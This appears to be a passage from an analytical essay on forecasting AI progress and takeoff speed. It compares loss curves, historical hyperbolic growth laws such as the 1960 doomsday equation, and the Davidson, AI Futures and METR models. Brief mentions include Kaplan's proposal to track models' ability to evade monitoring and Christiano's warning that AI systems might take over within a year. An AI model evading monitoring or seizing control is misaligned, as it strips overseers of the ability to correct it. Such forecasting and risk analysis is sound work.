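The loss curve is not smooth either. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, however, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In late 2025, a forecaster who looked only at OpenAI's loss would have seen stagnation despite the rapid progress on the index.

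Part of the pattern may be measurement error. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of unseen text was small. Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact, but Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt about this.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important for forecasting is that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

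These gains can be large. In one comparison in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If a point on this scale means about the same as a point on Epoch's index, the 22-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. A model with lower loss can even be less capable. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

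Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. They could easily change their training in ways that worsened the loss without making the model worse. Or they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing AI that doesn't do what people intend. Either response would also make loss unreliable for forecasting, because companies would have a reason to distort the curve that forecasters were extrapolating. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

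Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, the capability of models with the same perplexity has risen 52% as fast as that of the best models (95% interval 35% to 75%). This suggests that perplexity misses a good part of recent progress, and that freezing it would at most halve the pace. If the same share applied to the most capable models overall, they would still gain about seven points a year. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially if a limit left companies with no other way to improve their models.

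### Predicting minds smarter than ours

These difficulties all concern how capable AI will be. Vernor Vinge raised a separate one in a 1993 essay on the singularity. He argued that people can't foresee what minds much smarter than their own will do, so their models of the future stop working once such minds exist. Science fiction writers like Vinge face this problem when they invent plans for characters much smarter than themselves.

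Vinge's argument would hold even if growth were slow. If capability rose in a straight line and took a century to go far beyond the human level, people could forecast the level accurately and still not know what the systems would invent. But growth towards a singularity would be hard to forecast even if every system along the way did only what people told it to do.

Yudkowsky has answered Vinge with an example from chess. A beginner who plays a master can't predict the master's moves, because anyone who could do that reliably would play just as well. But the beginner can confidently predict that the master will win. As the gap in skill grows, the result becomes easier to predict, even though the moves become harder to predict. In the table of chess ratings, the stronger player wins 91% of games with a lead of 400 points and 99% with a lead of 800.

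The example works because everybody knows what the master wants and the rules don't change. If the master might be trying to lose, or if two masters play each other, the beginner can no longer predict the winner. Similarly, after AGI, people may not know what an AI system is trying to achieve, and several systems of similar ability may pursue conflicting goals. The reply therefore works best for forecasts about a single very capable system with a known goal and no equal.

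AI research fits that description fairly well. Its goals are clear and often measurable, such as a better score from the same computing power, so it is reasonable to predict that very capable AI researchers will find improvements without knowing what those improvements will be. Forecasters have succeeded this way before, correctly predicting that the cost of computing would keep falling along its trend without foreseeing the several changes of technology along the way. But the chess example supports a prediction only about the direction of change. Whether better AI researchers will double the pace of progress or multiply it by a hundred depends on the growth law.

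Forecasters can also rule out some things smarter minds might do. Genewein and colleagues propose studying ASI by starting from the theoretical limit of intelligence as well as from today's systems. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, gets the highest possible score on his and Legg's universal measure of intelligence. No computer could run it exactly, but it sets a bound on how much any system can learn from a given amount of data. An ASI can't exceed that bound, send a signal faster than light or find a winning strategy in a game that has none. These limits still leave an enormous range of behaviour open, so they answer only a small part of Vinge's argument.

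### When forecasts get easier

Forecasting would become easier if progress settled into a slower growth law. In this section's first example, exponents from 1.00 to 1.15 gave capability values from 256 to 145,000 after eight years. With exponents of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, and everything else the same, the values after eight years are 14, 16, 19 and 22. The exponents are just as far apart, but the highest value is only about one and a half times the lowest. Capability also never becomes infinite at a finite date, so forecasters don't have to predict that date.

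A physical limit on speed can have the same effect. If the resources available to AI could grow only as fast as a civilisation spread through space, they would grow at most with the cube of time. With cubic growth, a forecaster who overestimated the speed of expansion by 10% would overestimate resources by 33% (1.1³ = 1.33), no matter how far ahead they forecast.

Progress is also easier to forecast when it has a known ceiling. Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that companies used for years to compare language models. Scores rose from 86.4% for GPT-4 to 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 a year later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. By 2025 it was therefore easy to forecast MMLU scores to within a few points, however far ahead. But such a forecast covered only the test, and models kept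 improving at work that MMLU doesn't measure. Companies stopped reporting the score.

The ceiling on MMLU scores was easy to find because people had checked the questions. But a flat stretch in overall AI capability may be either a ceiling or a pause before developers find a better method. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat for almost three years, long enough to look permanent, before it fell steeply in 2026.

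## A test from history: extrapolating growth towards infinity

In November 1960, the journal *Science* printed a forecast that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) cites United Nations data for that figure. The forecast came from a hyperbolic growth law that had fitted almost two thousand years of population estimates. Some forecasters now apply the same kind of law to AI.

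### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from a doubt about the S-shaped curve that biologists had fitted to fruit flies in milk bottles. Flies in a crowded bottle compete, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting its members. The three therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with population N:

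(1/N)·dN/dt = a·N^(1/k)

This is the growth law with an exponent p of 1 + 1/k. They fitted its solution to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where t is the year. The typical deviation from the estimates was 7%. With k at 0.990, p is 2.01, so each doubling of the population doubles its growth rate and takes about half of the time left before the singularity.

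The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster and colleagues didn't seriously predict an infinite population either. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculated that this would require roughly halving the 1960 birth rate. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that the expectation of such control matters more than the date. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that the birth rate has since fallen by about half, though mostly because people chose smaller families.

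| Year | Formula, start of year | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 1999 | 6.6 billion | 6 billion |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 8 billion |

For three decades after publication, the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby lists two follow-ups in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. But even with the singularity in 2032, the latest date in the error range, and the other constants unchanged, the formula would have given almost 20 billion people for 2023.

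The formula's failure showed up much earlier in the population growth rate than in total population. Roodman notes that the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula implied only 1.7%. Population grew so fast in the 1960s that it got ahead of the formula's predictions, so the totals still seemed to fit almost twenty years after growth had stopped accelerating. By 1987, the formula required growth of 2.5% a year, which the world as a whole had never reached.

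### Why the date seemed to become more certain

Von Foerster and colleagues calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have dated the singularity with the population estimates available to them. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The researchers put their own accuracy at about ten years. The table compares these errors with the time left before the singularity, using a representative year for each ruler.

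| Forecaster | Error in the date | Time left until 2027 | Error as a share of time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne, 800 | 300 years | 1,227 years | 24% |
| Elizabeth I, 1600 | 110 years | 427 years | 26% |
| Napoleon, 1810 | 30 years | 217 years | 14% |
| Von Foerster, 1960 | 10 years | 67 years | 15% |

Most of the improvement comes from the date getting closer. When k is close to 1, the time left is about 1 divided by the growth rate, so a 20% error in the growth rate causes an error of roughly 20% in the time left. That error is about 245 years in Charlemagne's case and 13 in von Foerster's. The estimates converge for as long as the law holds, but their convergence is not evidence of how much longer it will hold. The margin of 5.5 years has the same limitation because it assumes that the law is correct.

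Once growth stops accelerating, the predicted date of the singularity moves later. The same rule gives a singularity in 2015 when applied to the growth rate at its 1968 peak. By 2020 the growth rate had halved, and the rule gives 2114.

Von Foerster and colleagues were also reassured that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. That is correct in calendar time, but their formula has population doubling just under five times between the year 0 and 1960, five more times by the end of 2024, and infinitely often in the two years after that. Doublings measure how far they had to trust the formula, and in doublings the extrapolation was far longer than the record.

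### When the hyperbola began and ended

Using much better data, Yakovenko (2025) finds in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that no single law covers the whole of history. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated slowly until around 1700. From 1700 to 2000, population followed a steeper hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960, but the data no longer fit that curve after 2000. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

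This undermines the story about the rulers. The curve Yakovenko fits to the period before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130. A forecaster using it in 1700 would have missed the date given by the later hyperbola by 1,100 years, whereas von Foerster and colleagues thought Elizabeth I could have come within 110 years. They had fitted one law to the entire period, so the early data seemed to give the same date as the later data. Yakovenko uses more estimates and a more flexible curve, though figures for the distant past are rough in both analyses.

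Yakovenko then replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. He argues that population growth can't keep accelerating once the time needed for substantial growth shrinks to a human lifetime. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. By the UN's count, the world already has more people than Yakovenko's maximum, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower.

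Yakovenko's curve is symmetrical, so it falls as fast as it rose and returns to the 1998 level of 5.8 billion in 2062. That would require an average decline of 1.1% a year for 32 years. The symmetry comes from the formula he chose, and the barely two decades of data since 2000 are too few to tell whether population will follow it. He accepts that the peak might come a decade or two later, still well before the UN's date.

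### Extrapolating economic output

Economic output might be a better guide than population, because it has kept growing while families have shrunk. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted population, world output and stock-market indices with curves that reach infinity at a finite date. They concluded that all three pointed to a singularity in 2052, plus or minus ten years.

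The predicted date depends heavily on which curve is fitted. A simple power law fitted to population gives 2078. Adding oscillations that get faster as the singularity approaches gives 2056 in the best fit and 2079 in the second best. Johansen and Sornette got their ten-year margin by refitting the oscillating curve after removing or adding a few data points, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty about which curve is right. They also excluded one of their eight data sets, which ended in 1970 and gave a significantly different result.

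The agreement between population and output is also less impressive than it looks. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so historians' estimates of output are largely estimates of population multiplied by a constant. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE, for example, is four million people times $400 each. He quotes a standard source of population figures, which says "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often," so some of the population estimates may be guesses too.

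Johansen and Sornette knew that the population growth rate had peaked around 1970. They interpreted the peak as the start of the transition, because friction and limited resources round off any real singularity. The eighty years between the peak and their predicted singularity are only 4% of the period they studied. But on this reading, a slowdown confirms the theory as much as an acceleration would. The theory also gives little idea of what comes next, since the possibilities they list range from a severe recession to the colonisation of other planets.

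In Roodman's growth model, output tends to rise at a rate that depends on its current level, but random disturbances push it up or down. A shock such as the Black Death changes the size of the economy, and so changes how fast it grows afterwards. Roodman fitted the model to gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and used it to simulate thousands of alternative histories. The date when output becomes infinite varies enormously. In one of the first twenty simulations, it happens by 3000 BCE, and in others output is still finite in 5000 CE. Real history stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

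Nearly all simulations that start from the economy of 2019 reach infinite output, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity only a possibility, but in the model the probability that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69. No evidence about the real economy could justify such confidence, and Roodman points out that the calculation ignores uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure.

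He also tested the model by fitting it only to data before a given date, simulating the next period and checking where the real figure fell among the results. If the model were right, the real figures would be spread evenly from low to high. Those for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand for any three given dates. The Industrial Revolution was therefore a bigger break than the model allows. Hanson's separate modes of growth fit this part of the record better. The four figures since 1990 were all low.

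The model can't represent a permanent slowdown because it applies one growth law to all 12,000 years. The weak growth of recent decades therefore counts as a run of bad luck, and every simulated future starts accelerating again from the level of 2019. The power-law curve with a singularity in 2047 reaches $500 trillion in 2037. Getting there from $74 trillion in 2019 would take average growth of 11% a year, three times the pace between 2000 and 2019. Roodman says it is hard to know whether the slowdown is permanent or a pause of a century or so. A statistical fit can't settle that without an explanation of why growth sped up.

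### People, ideas and more people

The usual account is a loop in which people have ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The economist Michael Kremer modelled it in 1993, and Johansen and Sornette set out his three equations. Output Y leaves everyone at subsistence, so it is proportional to population L. It also depends on technology A and on a fixed supply of land, which holds it back more strongly the larger α is. And every person adds to the growth of technology:

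Y ∝ L

Y ∝ (A·L)^(1−α)

(1/A)·dA/dt = B·L

The first two equations together mean that technology 1% better supports (1−α)/α per cent more people. Population therefore grows (1−α)/α times as fast as technology, and

(1/L)·dL/dt = B·L·(1−α)/α

The growth rate is proportional to population, so p is 2, almost exactly what von Foerster and colleagues had measured. Kremer found roughly this relationship in population estimates going back a million years. The model also implies that, among isolated regions, technology should advance faster in those with larger populations. This fits the lead that Eurasia and Africa had over the Americas, and that Australia had over Tasmania.

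Ideas can drive such acceleration because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and reinvests its output in all four. Over three generations, output rises from 1 to 4, then 36, then 1,764. If technology stays at its starting level, output only doubles each generation, to 2, 4 and 8.

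The loop broke in the twentieth century because richer families had fewer children, so almost all extra output went into higher living standards instead of more people. If L stops growing in Kremer's third equation, technology improves by a constant percentage each year, and hyperbolic growth becomes exponential. Machines replaced a great deal of human labour during the same period, but machines such as tractors couldn't invent better technology. This would explain why economic growth stopped accelerating at about the time that population growth did.

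The link would soon have broken anyway. Suppose a human population can grow by at most 4% a year, even with large families and low child mortality. The growth rate predicted by the doomsday equation passes 4% in 2002.

But population can't be the whole explanation, because the number of researchers kept rising exponentially as countries sent more people to university. As in the Jones model, ideas must also have become harder to find.

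### Whether AI would restore the loop

If AI systems can do research, higher output can again lead to more researchers, because a richer company or country can run more of these systems. They needn't be cleverer than people for this to work, as long as spending more money reliably produces more research. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion if the long-run pattern continues.

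History supports part of this argument. Growth accelerated for thousands of years while extra output led to more people, and it stopped accelerating when extra output no longer did. This feedback loop seems to be real, and restoring it could plausibly make growth accelerate again.

The historical exponent is a much weaker guide. Erdil took a p of about 1.5 from Roodman's fit and applied it to AI, but the human loop and the AI loop may differ in strength. If ideas get harder to find as they accumulate, for example, Kremer's third equation becomes (1/A)·dA/dt = B·L/A^β. The exponent for population, and for output at subsistence, is then 2 − β·α/(1−α). For AI software on a fixed stock of chips, where 1% more efficient software supplies 1% more researchers, the exponent is 2 − β. The table shows the β that would produce the historical exponent of 1.5, and what the same β would mean for AI.

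| α (drag from fixed land) | Extra people from 1% better technology | β needed for a historical p of 1.5 | p for AI with the same β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 2% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1/2 | 1% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The same history is compatible with AI progress that slows down, grows exponentially or accelerates towards a singularity. If improvements in farming once produced more than proportional increases in population, the human loop could have accelerated even while ideas were quickly getting harder to find. AI on fixed chips would lack that advantage, but it might make up for this by earning money for more chips. AI research may also get harder at a different rate from technology in general. Only measurements of AI research can show which row is closest.

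The loops would also run into different limits. A child takes about twenty years to become a researcher, while a company can copy a trained AI system in minutes, so lifespans don't limit AI growth as they limit population growth. AI growth is limited instead by how long it takes to train systems and build chip factories.

The failure of the doomsday equation also does not show that a hyperbolic law for AI would fail equally soon. It is one case, famous because of its title, and some technological trends have lasted much longer than sceptics expected. The equation failed because people changed how many children they wanted, which the 24 population estimates could not have revealed. Even so, it predicted the population to within about 12% until the end of the century, as the population doubled from three billion to six billion. That was only one doubling, and the tenfold pace of AI research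 that Chan and colleagues calculated would take eight or nine.

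## How the years after AGI are forecast today

Many recent forecasters simulate the feedback loop behind AI progress, because a curve fitted to the past can't show whether that loop has changed. They estimate how much AI research AI systems can do, how much this speeds up research, and how soon better systems follow. Others rely on expert judgement. Both kinds of forecast have shifted a lot within a year or two, and not always in the same direction.

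### Davidson's model of automation

Tom Davidson built an influential early simulation in 2023 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020 and counted a task as readily automatable if organisations could profitably switch to AI within a year. AI that could automate all the tasks would match human professionals, which is a somewhat higher bar for AGI than matching the median person.

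The simulation starts from Davidson's best guess that the AI at the top would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the AI at the bottom, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. Developers increase effective compute by improving software, getting more computation per dollar and spending more on the largest training run. If people did all the work, Davidson expected the product of these three to grow about threefold a year, so getting from the bottom to the top would take eight years. A more careful version with extra bottlenecks gave 12 years.

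He then let AI take over more tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy as training runs grow. Research speeds up and a richer economy pays for larger runs, so AI takes over still more tasks. With Davidson's best guesses, this loop cut the climb from 12 years to five. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random, the median fell to about three years, partly because the inputs depend on one another. For example, if AGI is fairly easy to train, the distance must also be small.

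| Chance that the climb takes no longer than this | Simulation | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

Davidson made his own range wider than the simulation's at both ends, to allow for sudden jumps around AGI and for delays in training and deploying new systems.

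He paid less attention to what happens after AGI, but guessed that AI far better than people at almost all cognitive tasks would follow in less than a year. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and AGI would multiply research effort more than tenfold. If the pace of progress rose in proportion to effort, a tenfold increase would cut each doubling to about five weeks. But if researchers duplicated each other's work so much that λ was 0.5, the pace would only triple and a doubling would take almost four months.

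Davidson's model originally gave 2043 as the median year for AGI. Computing and algorithms improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. At that rate, developers would close Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in four years, even without help from AI.

### The AI Futures Model

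In April 2025, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In December 2025, the group replaced the simulation behind the scenario with the AI Futures Model, which follows a leading AI company through three stages.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, meaning the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version estimated when this would happen by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizon to a length that the forecasters thought sufficient.

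The second stage concerns research taste, the ability to choose research directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. It ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary.

In the third stage, AI improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence. The model defines ASI as a system that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. This definition compares AI with individuals, so it is probably easier to meet than one that requires outperforming large organisations of experts.

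Acceleration in the third stage depends mainly on research taste improving faster than ideas get harder to find. If a company got no more chips and its coding stopped improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the model's median case as of December 2025. In 38% of simulations, each doubling took less time than the last, and in 17% it took at most about 70% as long. In the full simulation, the company does get more chips, so progress can be fast even when taste alone wouldn't sustain acceleration.

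With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, 26% of simulations went from an automated coder to ASI within one year and 43% within three years. Lifland's own probabilities were 30% and 60%. He put the three-year figure well above the model's because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

In 2026, Lifland told a reader of the AI Futures Project that the speed at which research taste improves is by far the most important parameter for takeoff. Kokotajlo had set it at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Using Lifland's value with Kokotajlo's other settings lengthened the time from automated coder to ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years. In August the group also began simulating the training run needed to use better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model.

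The date of the automated coder depends mostly on a different parameter, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing this parameter alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The required time horizon matters much less. Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need to complete year-long tasks at an 80% success rate, while Lifland thought the tasks would need to be 125 years long. The difference is seven doublings, which would take more than two and a half years at 4.5 months each. In the model it delayed the automated coder by only 14 months, because the doublings get shorter and AI speeds up the research.

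METR's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33. It modifies the Jones equation by dividing human labour L by the share of research tasks that AI can't yet do:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, C is computing power, and f is the share of tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so their effort per task rises as f does. The model assumes that f never reaches 100%, and it leaves out superhuman research taste and super-exponential growth in time horizons. The model's median date for 99% automation is still 2032, and in most simulations research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

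In these simulations, software efficiency grows more slowly than exponentially in the long run, but the next decade still brings enormous change. The forecast assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. It also depends on rough guesses about how quickly models automate more tasks as they improve.

### A curve that had to reach infinity

The older simulation behind *AI 2027* drew a long critique in 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. One of its two methods started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and extended it to the level required for a superhuman coder. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve with constant doubling times and about 40% to a super-exponential one, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time needed for infinitely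 many doublings is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, regardless of its starting value or the level a superhuman coder needs. A reader of the forecast tested this by starting the simulation with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, and the median was 2035.

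The simulation varied many inputs at random but kept the 10% reduction fixed, even though the date depends on it directly. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the time horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and with 15% it would do so after 30. The forecasters also gave little reason for choosing this curve. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length might have an infinite time horizon, but doubted that this revealed much about the next few years. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show whether doublings are already getting shorter, or by how much.

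Fitting a curve to past data couldn't determine how fast time horizons will grow. titotal found two faster-than-exponential curves that matched METR's 11 data points almost equally well. In one, the time horizon reached infinity by 2030, while in the other it was only a few months that year.

The forecasters' preferred method was supposed to start from a curve fitted to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks. The critique also found that the code never used this curve, because the forecasters had entered the dates themselves. Lifland replied that the curve had informed their judgement.

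Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and disagreed with others. He used a probability distribution for the rate at which doublings shorten, removed a weak argument for the super-exponential curve, and agreed that a widely shared graph didn't represent the model's output. In the new model of December 2025, full coding automation arrives three to five years later than in the old one. The group attributed about two years of this difference to a smaller effect from AI assistance before full automation. The old simulation hadn't properly allowed for diminishing returns, and it had estimated the effect of intermediate systems incorrectly.

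The new model kept super-exponential growth in the time horizon as its default, though users can change it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. The forecasters prefer the second, which depends much less on the exact shape of the curve.

Lifland's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. The criticisms of the method were largely right, but events in 2026 suggest that the forecast moved in the wrong direction. A flawed model can produce a roughly correct date, and correcting one of its errors can leave a larger error in the opposite direction.

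### The revision of November 2026

The forecasts reversed direction in 2026 and moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Their August forecasts changed little.

A much larger change followed METR's investigation of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that the combined benchmark score of Anthropic's models had risen about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from 15 before, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95% interval for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about test difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the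 extra speed by October 2026.

If 80% of the additional 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. If research speeds up only with the cube root of labour, as in one of the calculations by Cunningham and colleagues, researchers would have to become about five times as productive for this to happen. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model.

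In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

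| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extrapolated in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Gain in research productivity per capability point | July or December 2027 |
| Automation of research tasks at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

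The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since several rely on data from the same company. The earliest date is the hardest to interpret. Lifland and colleagues obtained it by discarding every simulation that failed to match METR's estimate of the speed-up. Almost all of them failed, so the date comes from the few that remained, which had unusual settings. If the model missed the speed-up because its structure is wrong, those settings may predict later progress poorly. The dates were later when the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

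Agreement between forecasting methods had already proved to be weak protection against error. In August, three methods of estimating when the automated coder would arrive gave similar answers, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The group acknowledged that it might have chosen parameters that confirmed its existing views, although it had tried to choose them without looking at the results first.

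Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Anthropic's benchmark trend is public, but 凤凰网 reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for judging its main conclusions, saying it might help competitors. The published record therefore supports the 1.9-fold acceleration much better than the 80% attributed to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic had redacted material on this point too.

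*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed predicted in the 2025 scenario. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. Yet the 1.7-fold speed-up in research from AI came about five months earlier than in the scenario. These findings can both be true because the percentages cover many measures of progress since 2025, while the speed-up is AI's current effect on research. If the speed-up estimate is right, the gap between measured and predicted progress should close.

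### What experts expect

Experts' answers in surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for the automation of all human occupations. In late 2025, a combination of forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold gave even odds of AGI by 2030. None of these forecasts covers how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence, so they can't replace the simulations.

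More recent forecasts have moved towards faster change. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP, a recurring survey of experts and skilled forecasters, asked its panel how large an impact AI would have by 2040. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) expected a larger impact than they had the previous summer.

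In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests it would have worked fairly well to assume that whatever company leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

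This record is short and comes from a period of rapid progress, so it favours anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress. The forecasts in it were also about AI below or near the human level. Company leaders may understand their next models well without knowing whether r will stay above 1 for another ten doublings.

Christiano has also revised his view. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), after METR's report he predicted very rapid progress soon and said AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. This warning is compatible with his long-standing expectation of a smooth takeoff. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

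### Weighting several growth laws

A forecaster who doesn't know which growth law applies can use several and change their weights as evidence arrives. Suppose capability starts at 1, k is 0.693 per year, and the forecaster considers exponents of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. After a year, a measurement with a typical error of 15% gives a capability of 2.2. The forecaster then multiplies each law's weight by how likely that result was under the law, and rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

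| Growth law | Initial weight | Predicted capability after one year | Time to reach 100 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 20% | 1.8 | 26 years | 11% |
| p = 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 6.6 years | 53% |
| p = 1.5 | 30% | 2.3 | 2.6 years | 36% |

The chance that capability reaches 100 within five years of the start rises from 30% to 36%. The initial weights gave an average wait of 9.3 years, which matches none of the laws, so the forecaster should report each date with its probability.

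Suppose the next measurement, a year later, is 4.4. The three laws predicted 2.9, 4.0 and 10.6. The exponential law's weight rises to more than 99%, and the chance of reaching 100 within five years falls to almost zero.

That confidence would be a mistake. The calculation assumes that one of three exact laws is true and that k is known, whereas a real forecaster has to estimate k from the same data and consider every exponent in between. The law might also change, so it is sensible to reserve some probability, perhaps 10% or 20%, for possibilities outside the list. Even a detailed simulation with uncertain inputs can be too narrow, as the AI Futures Model was when it gave a 1.7-fold speed-up a probability below 4%.

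Forecasters can make such allowances by hand. In the August update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. He also gave a 25% chance that some unknown bottleneck would make the transition from automated coder to expert-level AI take at least six months. To allow for faster chip production, he capped the length of many of the slowest transitions. These adjustments are guesses, but they explicitly account for factors the model leaves out.

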